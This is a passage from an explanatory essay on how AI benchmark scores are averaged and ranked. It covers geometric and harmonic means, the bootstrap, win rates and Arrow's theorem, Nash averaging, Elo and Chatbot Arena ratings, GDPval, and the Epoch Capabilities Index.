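If every score is capped at 1 before averaging, low scores still pull the average down, but scores above 1 earn no extra credit. The optimality gap is the average shortfall from 1, so it equals 1 minus the capped mean. Both measures suit someone who wants a system to be good enough at everything. Like the cap in ARC-AGI-3, they can't distinguish between systems that beat the human baseline on every task.

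Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean for most comparisons. It pools the scores from every task and every run, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With 26 games and ten runs of each, that means dropping 65 scores at each end and averaging the middle 130. (The interquartile means in the table above use only three scores each, so the lowest and highest count at a quarter of their normal weight.) The interquartile mean uses far more of the data than the median does, so it varies less from one set of runs to the next. However, the worst quarter of a system's scores could all fall to zero without changing the result, which is a serious drawback if the evaluator is worried about those failures.

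### Fleming and Wallace's case for the geometric mean

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the *n*th root:

geometric mean = (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Doubling any task's score has the same effect on the geometric mean, whether the score goes from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 1 to 2. Uneven results therefore lower it a lot. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for video generation, compares scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 with scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.05. Both sets have an arithmetic mean of 0.6, but the second has a geometric mean of only 0.335.

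The best-known argument for it comes from computer engineering, where people time a set of programs on several machines and divide each time by that of a reference machine. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions and that the geometric mean avoids them. The problem is easy to see with two computers from a later article by Smith:

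| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| Program 2 | 1,000 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Total | 1,001 seconds | 110 seconds |

Suppose computer 2 takes 10 times as long as computer 1 on one program and 0.1 times as long on another. With computer 1 as the reference, the arithmetic mean of computer 2's ratios is 5.05, so computer 2 looks about five times slower. With computer 2 as the reference, computer 1's ratios are 0.1 and 10, so computer 1 looks about five times slower. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. Changing the reference machine multiplies every computer's geometric mean by the same number, so it can't change how they compare.

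The same thing happens when we change the full mark for X, Y and Z. If the full mark is the maximum or record instead of the human score, X's geometric mean drops from 1.00 to 0.159 and Y's from 0.98 to 0.155. X is about 2% ahead both times, but with the arithmetic mean, the same change reversed their order. An evaluator who only needs a ranking can use the geometric mean without choosing between the human and the record as the full mark.

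The geometric mean still depends on the lower reference. If we divide the raw scores by the human's without first subtracting chance, X gets 0.995 and Y gets 1.019, so Y comes first. In the exam, subtracting the 25 points available from guessing reduces X's score from 85 to 60 and Y's from 70 to 45, which raises the ratio between them from 1.21 to 1.33. The geometric mean depends entirely on ratios like these, so it removes the dependence on the unit but not on the zero. Fleming and Wallace didn't have this problem because running times have a true zero.

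A score of zero is also a problem because it makes the whole product zero, and scores below chance can leave no meaningful root. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI models, replaces anything below one billionth with one billionth. This barely affects organisations without zeros, but for the others the result depends largely on the floor chosen. For example, scores of 1, 1 and 0 have a geometric mean of 0.001 with that floor and 0.22 with a floor of 0.01.

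### The objection from total time

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". In the table above, the geometric mean gives a tie, although computer 2 finishes both programs in about a ninth of the time.

Smith also reworked an example from Fleming and Wallace in which one program makes up 60% of the workload and another makes up 40%. One processor takes 10 and 80 units of time on the two programs, and another takes 20 and 40. Their weighted arithmetic means are 38 and 28, which makes the first processor the slowest of the three in the example. Their weighted geometric means are 23.0 and 26.4, which makes the first processor the fastest. Smith advised adding up the times first and normalising afterwards, if at all.

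I think Smith's advice is right for computers with a known list of jobs to run, because the seconds spent on each program add up to the total time someone waits. It doesn't help with X, Y and Z, because exam marks and game points have no such total, which normalising was supposed to make up for.

Engineers still disagree about which mean to use. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, proposes choosing the mean by asking what counts as an equal improvement. Total time matters if a second saved is worth the same in any program, while the geometric mean is correct if a 10% speed-up is worth the same in any program. On one server, two programs from a standard test suite take 503 and 113 seconds, but nobody thinks the first is four and a half times as important. Nematallah therefore favours the geometric mean for such suites, and objects that a 2024 argument for the harmonic mean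 assumes the programs run one after another.

This test works well for AI, and it can justify using different means within one evaluation. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes, and Hardware* (2026) takes the arithmetic mean of scores on seven benchmarks but the geometric mean of the energy used. Adding questions to one benchmark raises every system's energy use on it by roughly the same factor, which cancels out when systems are compared by geometric mean. The choice of mean hardly affected the order of the systems in that paper. Capability scores pass the test less easily, because the geometric mean treats going from 1% to 2% as worth as much as going from 50% to 100%.

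### The harmonic mean in BIG-Bench Extra Hard

The harmonic mean punishes low scores even more:

harmonic mean = *n* ÷ (1/*s*₁ + 1/*s*₂ + … + 1/*s*ₙ)

If one of two scores rises from 1 to 10 and the other stays at 1, the arithmetic mean rises to 5.5, the geometric mean to 3.2 and the harmonic mean to 1.8. The harmonic mean stays below 2 however high the first score goes.

The harmonic mean is the natural average for speeds, because it equals total work divided by total time. It can also make sense for success rates. If a system succeeds half the time on one task and a tenth of the time on another, and each attempt is independent, it needs an average of 2 attempts at the first and 10 at the second. That averages 6 attempts per task, and the harmonic mean of the success rates is its reciprocal, one sixth. The harmonic mean is therefore useful to someone who has to pay for every attempt until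 the work is done.

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, uses the harmonic mean for a different reason. Its designers wanted to reward systems that reason well across tasks, and thought ordinary averages were too high for models that excelled at only a few. Since a single zero would make the harmonic mean zero, they added 1 to every percentage before averaging.

DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, had a plain average of about 35% over the 23 tasks, against 24% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its adjusted harmonic mean was lower, at 6.8 against 9.8. R1 scored zero on two tasks, which account for well over half of the sum of reciprocals that pulled its result down. The 1 added to each score matters just as much. If the designers had added 10 instead, R1 would have scored 27.2 and Gemini 25.4.

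At least one of those zeros may also be a poor measure of reasoning. The designers found that models that did worse than random guessing, as R1 did on one of the two tasks, had usually kept generating text until their output degenerated and contained no answer to mark. That failure matters to users, but it is odd to let it dominate a reasoning score.

### Showing the whole curve

We can avoid choosing an average by plotting, for every possible score τ, the share of results above it:

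*F*(τ) = number of scores above τ ÷ total number of scores

| Share of tasks with a score above | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Y | 100% | 67% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Z | 100% | 67% | 67% | 0% | 0% |

This curve gives several of the averages. It crosses 50% at the median. If no score is negative, the area under the whole curve is the arithmetic mean, and the area up to a score of 1 is the capped mean. XLand's percentile rule used the lower half of the same score distribution.

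X's curve is never below Z's, so Z cannot rank ahead of X on any average that rewards higher scores. The curves for X and Y cross. X is more often close to human level, while Y is more often far above it. Which is better depends on what the systems are for. Agarwal and colleagues found that curves usually cross when there are many tasks, so the plot often shows why two averages disagree but not which system is better.

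### How few runs researchers were comparing

All of these averages treat each score as exact, but a program trained twice with the same settings can get very different scores. Agarwal and colleagues found that researchers in reinforcement learning typically trained each program only 3 to 10 times per task, and often published a single average without indicating its uncertainty. They did so few runs mostly because of the computing time required. Five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games took over 1,000 days on one graphics processor.

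"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" reports 100 training runs per game for each of five programs on Atari 100k, a test that gives a program two to three hours of play to learn each of 26 games. The paper repeatedly draws small sets of these runs to show what researchers might have reported. Medians from a few runs varied so much that they could easily put the wrong program ahead. One program, DER, was probably better than another, OTR, although the published figures ranked OTR higher.

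Estimating a median reliably took about 50 to 100 runs. Even with 100 runs, two measurements of the same program could differ by 20%. To detect a true improvement of 25%, researchers would have needed about 25 runs, several times what most used.

Some of the apparent progress came from differences in scoring, not luck. The reported score for a program called CURL was its best result from ten evaluations during training, while others reported the result at the end. DER did far better than CURL when Agarwal and colleagues scored it the same way.

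### The bootstrap, step by step

Since most laboratories can't afford 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend estimating the uncertainty from the runs they have, with a method called the stratified bootstrap:

1. For each task, draw as many runs as there were originally, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the chosen average from the drawn runs.
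3. Repeat this many times. They used 50,000 repetitions.
4. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

Suppose a system scores 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 in three runs of one task and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in three runs of another, for a mean of 0.75. Redrawing three scores for each task, with replacement, might give 1.0, 1.2 and 1.2 for the first and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 for the second, for a mean of 0.80. Another draw might give 0.70. The spread of these means shows how much the original mean could have varied by chance.

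The intervals were reliable with ten runs per task but too narrow with three. When two systems' intervals overlap, the evaluator should calculate an interval for the difference between them, because overlap alone doesn't show that they are equally good. For example, when two programs called SPR and DrQ were compared with five runs, the interval for SPR's median minus DrQ's ran from -0.09 to 0.18, so the results didn't show which was better.

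This procedure keeps the tasks fixed, so the interval captures only random variation between runs. An evaluator who wants to know how the system would do on other tasks of the same kind can also draw the tasks at random, which usually makes the interval much wider.

### Variation between runs in 2026

A large language model can give different answers to the same question. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on 500 real software problems, ten times for each of 12 set-ups. The best and worst scores for the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Turning off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words didn't narrow this gap. Many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points from a single run.

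Y's lead on the arithmetic mean is that fragile. It disappears if Y solves 22.5% of the mathematics problems instead of 25%.

Other tests have been steadier. *Jais 3* (2026) ran each version of its Arabic language model three times, and almost 90% of results varied by less than a point. The exceptions were mostly small benchmarks, such as one with 100 questions. A steady average can still hide changes in individual results. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle-physics software, average scores barely moved over five repeats, but 49 of 280 individual results switched between pass and fail.

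More runs can only do so much, because the questions are a sample too. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate the two sources of uncertainty:

variance of the score = (*B* + *W* ÷ *R*) ÷ *N*

A model's success rate varies from one problem to another and between runs of the same problem. In one test, 16 models attempted 99 programming problems five times each. For the median model, the variation between runs was about a third of the variation between problems, so even an unlimited number of runs would have narrowed the interval around its score by only 14%. Adding problems reduces the uncertainty from both sources. Of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the resulting leaderboard, 12 were too close to separate.

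That conclusion applies to people who want to predict performance on new problems. Someone who cares only about those 99 problems can ignore *B*, and repeated runs are what they need.

An interval around an average also doesn't show how badly a single run might do. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained a common type of program 100 times to swing up a pendulum, and about 30% of the runs failed. Adding runs shrinks the interval around the average towards zero but doesn't lower the failure rate. They suggest also reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs, which is good advice for anyone who has to rely on one trained system.

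### Which average suits which question

The choice comes down to what the evaluator would accept in exchange for a failure.

| What the evaluator wants to know | Suitable figure |
|---|---|
| How much value a system produces in total, when a point is worth the same on every task | Arithmetic mean |
| How it does on a typical task, whatever happens on the rest | Median |
| How far it is from being good enough at everything | Capped mean or optimality gap |
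| Which of two training methods is better, from a handful of runs | Interquartile mean |
| Which system is better when equal percentage gains are worth the same and every task has a true zero | Geometric mean |
| How much time or how many attempts a fixed list of jobs will take | Harmonic mean of speeds or success rates |
| Several of these at once, or no agreed purpose | The full curve |

The evaluator should pick the row before seeing the results, then report an interval for the difference between the leading systems. For X and Y, the first row is hard to defend because it means counting one extra percentage point in mathematics as much as six in the exam.

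## Ranking systems by comparison when no score is shared

To use any of the averages above, an evaluator has to decide how much a point on one task is worth in points on another. Counting only which system did better on each task avoids that decision and removes the need for a zero and a full mark.

### Counting wins

The simplest measure of this kind is the mean win rate:

mean win rate = average over tasks of (other systems beaten ÷ number of other systems)

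Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) used mean win rate to rank models in HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a family of public leaderboards. HELM scored some tests by accuracy and others by different metrics, such as how closely a translation matched a reference. In *HELM Lite* (2023), Liang, Mai and colleagues called averaging such different metrics dubious, whereas a win means the same thing under any metric. They also acknowledged that nobody can interpret a mean win rate without knowing which other models were compared.

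The invented systems X, Y and Z show how serious this is. X has a win rate of 1 in the exam and the game, where it comes first, and 0 in mathematics, where it comes last. If we added one or two weak systems that each scored 60 in the exam, 8 in mathematics and 3,000 in the game, each would have a mean of 0.59 on the human scale, well below Z's 0.83.

| Systems compared | X | Y | Z | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
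| X, Y and Z | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | X |
| With one weak system | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 | X and Y |
| With two weak systems | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 | Y |

Y beats the newcomers on all three tasks. X gains nothing from beating them in the exam and the game, where its win rate was already 1, and it loses to them in mathematics. Whether X or Y ranks first therefore depends on two systems that nobody would choose.

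This happened on the real HELM leaderboard. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) found that the top two models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the comparison included Cohere Medium, a smaller and weaker model. They expect this because developers usually release a model in several sizes. The smaller versions tend to have the same strengths as the largest but do slightly worse at everything, so the largest beats them on every test, while its rivals beat them only on some. A developer could push a model to the top by submitting many slightly damaged copies of it.

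Stanford CRFM stopped using the mean win rate in March 2025, when it launched the HELM Capabilities leaderboard. One reason was that a model's win rate depends on which other models are included. The other was that a small change in a score can reverse the order of two models, and the win rate counts a narrow win the same as a huge one. In the last row of the table, if X solved 9% of the mathematics problems instead of 5%, it would overtake both weak systems, and its win rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.83, returning it to first place.

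HELM Capabilities ranks models by their unweighted mean score on five tests, which brings back the problem that the win rate was meant to solve. One test consists of four-option science questions, on which guessing earns 25%. In another, other language models rate conversations from 1 to 10, and CRFM rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1. A gain of 0.1 counts the same on both. At launch, Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674, mainly because of a high score on one mathematics test.

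HELM is no longer a guide to the newest models under either method. It entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* page, and systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark* adds that CRFM plans no new evaluations for the official leaderboards.

### Arrow's theorem

The mean win rate is a version of the Borda count, a voting method in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate gets a point for every rival placed below it. Here the tasks are the voters and the systems are the candidates. Economists have known since 1950 that the trouble with weak systems isn't specific to this method. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

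- It produces a complete ranking without cycles, whatever the results on the tasks.
- If one system beats another on every task, it ranks higher.
- The order of two systems depends only on which of them did better on each task, and not on any third system.
- No single task always decides the order by itself.

The mean win rate breaks the third condition. An alternative is to rank one system above another if it wins on most tasks. X beats Y, Z and each of the weak systems on two tasks out of three, so X comes first however many weak systems we add. But this rule can break the first condition. If Z had scored 15,000 in the game instead of 7,200, X would beat Y, Y would beat Z and Z would beat X, each on two tasks out of three, so the rule would give no ranking.

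*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies the theorem to AI. It distinguishes ordinal benchmarks, which combine rankings, from cardinal ones, which combine numerical scores. The theorem covers only ordinal benchmarks. A cardinal benchmark also uses the size of the scores, but someone must first make them comparable.

They also measured how much this matters in practice, on eleven ordinal and seven cardinal benchmarks. The more the order of the models differed between a benchmark's tasks (its diversity), the more its overall ranking moved after a change that should be irrelevant (its sensitivity). Examples of such changes in *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024), the software that goes with the paper, are adding weak models and altering a metric in a way that shouldn't matter.

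If all three tasks put X ahead of Y and Y ahead of Z, adding another system could not change their order by win rate, and changing the score that counts as full marks could not change their order by arithmetic mean. But two of the three tasks would then be unnecessary for ranking them. Measuring general capability requires tasks that disagree, which makes the ranking less stable.

The theorem applies only to rules that must handle every conceivable set of results. If tasks disagree only in limited ways, majority comparisons may never produce a cycle. For example, suppose systems can be ordered from most cautious to most adventurous, and performance on each task peaks at some point on that line and falls steadily on either side. With an odd number of tasks and no ties, majority comparisons then always give a ranking without cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for ways past the impossibility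 in benchmarks with several criteria. An evaluator can at least check whether majority comparisons produce a cycle on their results, and use them if they don't.

### Nash averaging

Another approach is to keep the scores but let the results themselves determine how much each task counts. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a method called Nash averaging, which they wanted to be immune to redundant tasks and systems. It works as follows:

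1. Rescale each task so that the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 1.
2. Imagine a game between two players. One picks a mixture of systems and wants a high score. The other picks a mixture of tasks and wants that score to be low.
3. Find the Nash equilibrium of this game, as DeepMind later did for XLand. If there are several, take the one that spreads the weight most evenly.
4. Give each system its average score on the equilibrium mixture of tasks.

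The rescaled scores of X, Y and Z are:

| | Exam | Mathematics | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Y | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Z | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The player who picks systems should use X half the time and Y half the time. This mixture averages 0.75 on the exam and 0.50 on the other two tasks, so the opponent never picks the exam. The opponent splits the weight equally between mathematics and the game, because if either counted for more, the player picking systems would switch to the system that is good at it. X and Y therefore both get 0.50, and Z gets 0.29.

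Adding a second mathematics test with identical results lowers X's plain average of the rescaled scores from 0.67 to 0.50 and raises Y's from 0.50 to 0.63, which puts Y in the lead. Under Nash averaging, the two mathematics tests split the weight that one had before, a quarter each, and all three scores stay the same because the opponent gains nothing from having two copies of the same task to choose from.

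When Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published Atari results for 20 players on 54 games, the human tied for first place with the best programs. They concluded that programs had seemed better than humans because the collection had many games that suit programs and too few that test specifically human skills.

That conclusion is plausible, but the tie is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Every player with a share of the equilibrium mixture gets the same score, as X and Y did, so the method nearly always produces a tie at the top unless one player dominates. The result does show that the human was still good enough at some hard games to be included in the mixture.

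The example also shows the main weakness of Nash averaging, since the exam has no influence on the results. If we keep the scale fixed, X could score 100 or 80 on it without changing anyone's result. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) makes the same criticism, that Nash averaging may judge systems on just a few tasks even when there is plenty of data. It adds that a method that ignores copies of tasks gives the evaluator no way to weight an important task more heavily.

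Balduzzi and colleagues list other limits. The weights depend on which systems take part, so the method can't detect a difference between two tasks if it affects none of those systems. A tiny change in the results can also change the equilibrium sharply. In one of their three-player examples, the first and last players have half the weight each, and such a change gives all of it to the first. The rescaled scores also depend on which systems are included, as they did for Atari. If we add the two weak systems to our example, X and Y still tie, but their scores rise from 0.50 to 0.52.

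Nash averaging is therefore good for finding redundant tasks but poor for producing an overall score with a stated purpose. For example, a law firm that cares most about the exam wouldn't want a method that gives the exam no weight.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* goes back to treating tasks as voters and applies established voting methods to their rankings. These methods need no rescaling, and some always choose a system that beats each of the others on most tasks, if there is one. Those that do choose X in our example. Arrow's theorem still applies, so the evaluator has to decide which of its conditions to give up.

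### What an Elo rating means

Often there are no task scores to rank, only the results of contests between two systems at a time. Chess has the same problem, and its solution, named after Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating that predicts who will win:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

If A has 1,500 points and B has 1,300, the exponent is −0.5 and A's chance of winning is about 76%. Only the gap matters:

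| Gap in points | Chance that the higher-rated player wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A player with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64 games in 100, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies those odds by the same factor. The lead doesn't mean that one player is some percentage better than the other.

The same formula has an older form, the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every player a strength and sets A's chance at A's strength divided by the sum of the two. With strengths of 3 and 1, the stronger player wins 75% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 191 Elo points. In practice, the names usually refer to different ways of calculating the ratings. Elo's method changes them after every game:

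new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* is usually 16 or 32. With *K* at 32, A gains about 8 points for beating B but would lose about 24 for losing to B. Updating ratings after each game suits chess players, who improve and decline. A Bradley–Terry calculation instead finds the ratings that best fit all the games at once, so the order of the games doesn't matter. That is better for AI models that don't change between contests. Item response theory uses nearly the same curve, but replaces one of the players with a test question.

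The zero point of a rating scale is arbitrary, because adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. Ratings therefore form at best an interval scale. A chess rating of 1,500 and a conversation rating of 1,500 don't represent equal skill, and even ratings from two chess pools can't be compared unless some players compete in both. A rating also doesn't measure whether a system can do anything useful, since the highest-rated model in a pool may still write terrible legal contracts if all the others do too.

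Elo's formula also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will beat C even more often. Balduzzi and colleagues found three Go programs for which this was false. One version of AlphaGo beat another 70% of the time, the second always beat the program Zen, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. An extended version of Elo, which gives each player extra numbers describing its style, predicted all three correctly.

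Cycles like this also bring back the problem with copies. Suppose A nearly always beats B, B nearly always beats C, and C nearly always beats A. All three have the same rating. If we add a copy of C, B has two opponents it can beat and A has two that it can't, so B's rating rises and A's falls. This wouldn't happen if the formula fitted every pair perfectly. Our invented systems have the same problem. When every pair meets equally often, Bradley–Terry ratings rank systems by total wins. If we treat each task as a contest, including the two weak systems would therefore put Y above X, even though X beats Y.

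### The Arena

The best-known use of these ratings for AI is Chatbot Arena, a public website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types any request, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one before the site reveals the models' names. Its operators first used Elo's method and later switched to Bradley–Terry. They also adjust for length and formatting, since people tend to favour long, neatly laid-out answers.

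With this approach, nobody has to write questions or an answer key, new requests arrive all the time, and no system can reach a maximum score. But the rating measures which replies visitors prefer, on whatever they happen to ask. A visitor who doesn't know the answer to their own question may not notice that the more pleasant reply is wrong.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised the Arena for letting a few developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, which gave them far more training data than most of their competitors.

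Picking the version of a model with the highest measured rating inflates that rating even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 versions have the same true rating and the measurements have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead predicts winning only 53% of contests, but it is enough to move a model up several places where the leaders are close together. The advantage disappears if the operators discard the early votes and rate the released model on new ones.

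Arena data may matter more. In the paper's experiment, training on it raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test made of Arena-style requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 112%. This is the largest gain in the experiment and doesn't translate directly into Arena points, but it supports the claim that developers can train a model for Arena-style requests without making it better in general.

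The operators replied that they invited every developer to submit more models for testing, and that a developer who submitted fewer hadn't been treated unfairly. They also said it made no sense to publish scores for unreleased models that the public couldn't use. If small developers really had the same access, the first reply answers the charge that the Arena played favourites. The statistical objection remains, because picking the best of 27 inflates a score even when every developer is free to do it.

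The Arena has since become a business that sells evaluations to AI developers. Investors valued the company behind it at $1.7 billion in January 2026. The company has a reason to protect its reputation for fairness, but also to please the developers it ranks. The gaps between systems' ratings are more informative than their ranks, and a lead of a few points is best treated as a tie.

### Comparing AI with human professionals

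When the comparison includes people, readers can understand a system's result without knowing which other systems were compared. For example, a finding that a system's work is as good as a professional's half the time doesn't change when a new model is released.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) works this way. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering design. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. For each task, another expert in the same occupation reads the request and compares the professional's work with the AI's without being told which is which. The expert can prefer either one or call it a tie.

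In the original results from autumn 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The experts judged its work to be as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

These figures count ties in the AI's favour, so a model can reach 50% while losing to the professional more often than it wins. Suppose a model wins 35% of comparisons, ties 15% and loses 50%. Its published figure would be 50%, but the professional would get 65% by the same rule. Counting each tie as half a win is fairer, and gives the model 42.5% and the professional 57.5%. By either method, a model that reaches 83% is ahead unless about two thirds or more of its comparisons were ties.

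The margin of error also depends on the sample size. If experts judged each of the 220 public tasks once, a result of 70.9% would have a margin of about 6 percentage points. The rise from 47.6% to 83% is far too large to be due to chance, but two models 3 points apart may be equally good.

Blind judging also has limits, because an expert may recognise an AI's style and the work's appearance can influence the verdict. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. To save money, they also built an automated judge, which agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the experts themselves. Even a judge that perfectly copied one expert's verdicts would therefore often disagree with another expert.

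A win rate also does not measure how bad the losses are. If a model wrote a better contract than the lawyer in 83 cases out of 100 but left out an essential clause in several of the others, a client might reasonably prefer the lawyer. Like most benchmarks, GDPval also supplies a carefully written request, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that more context improved the models' results.

An evaluator could combine this with a rating by entering the professional as a player with a rating of zero. A system that wins 64% of its comparisons with the professional, counting ties as half, would then have a rating of about 100 points. The zero would have a clear meaning only for that kind of work and that group of professionals. As with Atari scores that treat human performance as full marks, a stronger group would lower every system's rating. Once systems win nearly every comparison with the professional,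 those comparisons no longer help to separate them. The evaluator would then have to compare the systems directly and use the older results to link their ratings to the human zero.

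## Estimating one hidden ability from many benchmarks

An Elo rating needs contests between systems. Item response theory produces a similar rating from ordinary test results by treating each question as an opponent, which a system beats by answering correctly. Examiners use it to compare students who have taken different tests.

The best-known version for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on 41 benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. Google DeepMind funded that paper and employed two of its authors, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, owns the index and runs it independently.

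### From ability to expected score

Epoch assumes that each system has a single capability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The link function, σ, is the curve that turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a score. Epoch uses the logistic curve, σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)), which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1:

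| *x* | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(*x*) | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a system should score 50%. Its slope measures how quickly the score rises with capability around that point. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a small improvement lets a system answer most of them. The slope is shallower when a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions.

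Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, which is based on Chollet's puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

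ARC-AGI separates systems much better than WeirdML at capabilities around 145, but is nearly useless for this at higher capabilities. As capability increases from 165 to 175, the score given by the equation rises from about 98% to nearly 100% on ARC-AGI, but from 83% to 91% on WeirdML.

Examiners normally apply item response theory to individual questions. Epoch treats each whole benchmark as one question with partial marks, because many developers publish only their totals. This lets it use far more results, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count for about twice as much. Duplicating a benchmark has the same effect in an equally weighted average.

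### Linking systems that never took the same test

Here is an invented example with three systems and two tests:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 50% | not taken |
| Middle system | 88% | 27% |
| New system | not taken | 73% |

Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1. The old system scored 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. A score of 88% corresponds to an *x* of 2, which puts the middle system 2 ÷ 0.1, or 20 points, above the easy test. Its score of 27% on the hard test puts it 10 points below that test, so the hard test is 30 points harder than the easy one. The new system is 10 points above the hard test and therefore 40 points ahead of the old system, even though the two took no test in common. We can also predict that the new system would score about 98% on the easy test and the old system about 5% on the hard test.

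With real data, a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

Some of the links between benchmarks are weak. In one of Epoch AI's charts, Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 54% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, and GPT-5 scored 27% on FrontierMath, which goes up to research level. OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems, falls between the two in difficulty. Only five models in the chart took both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, scoring between 82% and 92% on the first and between 1% and 7% on the second.

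So the link between those two tests depends on the ends of the S-curve, where small differences in score imply large differences in capability. On the logistic curve, going from 1% to 7% is as big a step as going from 50% to 88%. Other benchmarks in the index provide more links, but a scale that spans several generations of models has to rely on links like this one.

### Two anchors in place of a zero

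The zero is arbitrary, as it is for Elo ratings. The unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope leaves all the expected scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65.

For the published index, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150:

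index = 130 + 20 × (system − Claude 3.5 Sonnet) ÷ (GPT-5 − Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

The fraction is a normalised score with one AI model as the lower reference and another as the upper. An index of 160 means that a system is half as far beyond GPT-5 as GPT-5 is beyond Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not that it is twice as capable as a system at 80. Epoch AI says that the absolute values are meaningless on their own and that the choice of anchors is arbitrary.

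Revising an anchor model's estimated capability can change other models' scores. Suppose the estimated capabilities are 2.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.0 for GPT-5 and 3.5 for a newer system, which gives the newer system an index of 160. If more test results raise the estimate for GPT-5 to 3.1, GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition and the newer system drops to about 157. Epoch warns that values may shift slightly even for models whose own data haven't changed.

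### How Epoch fits the index now

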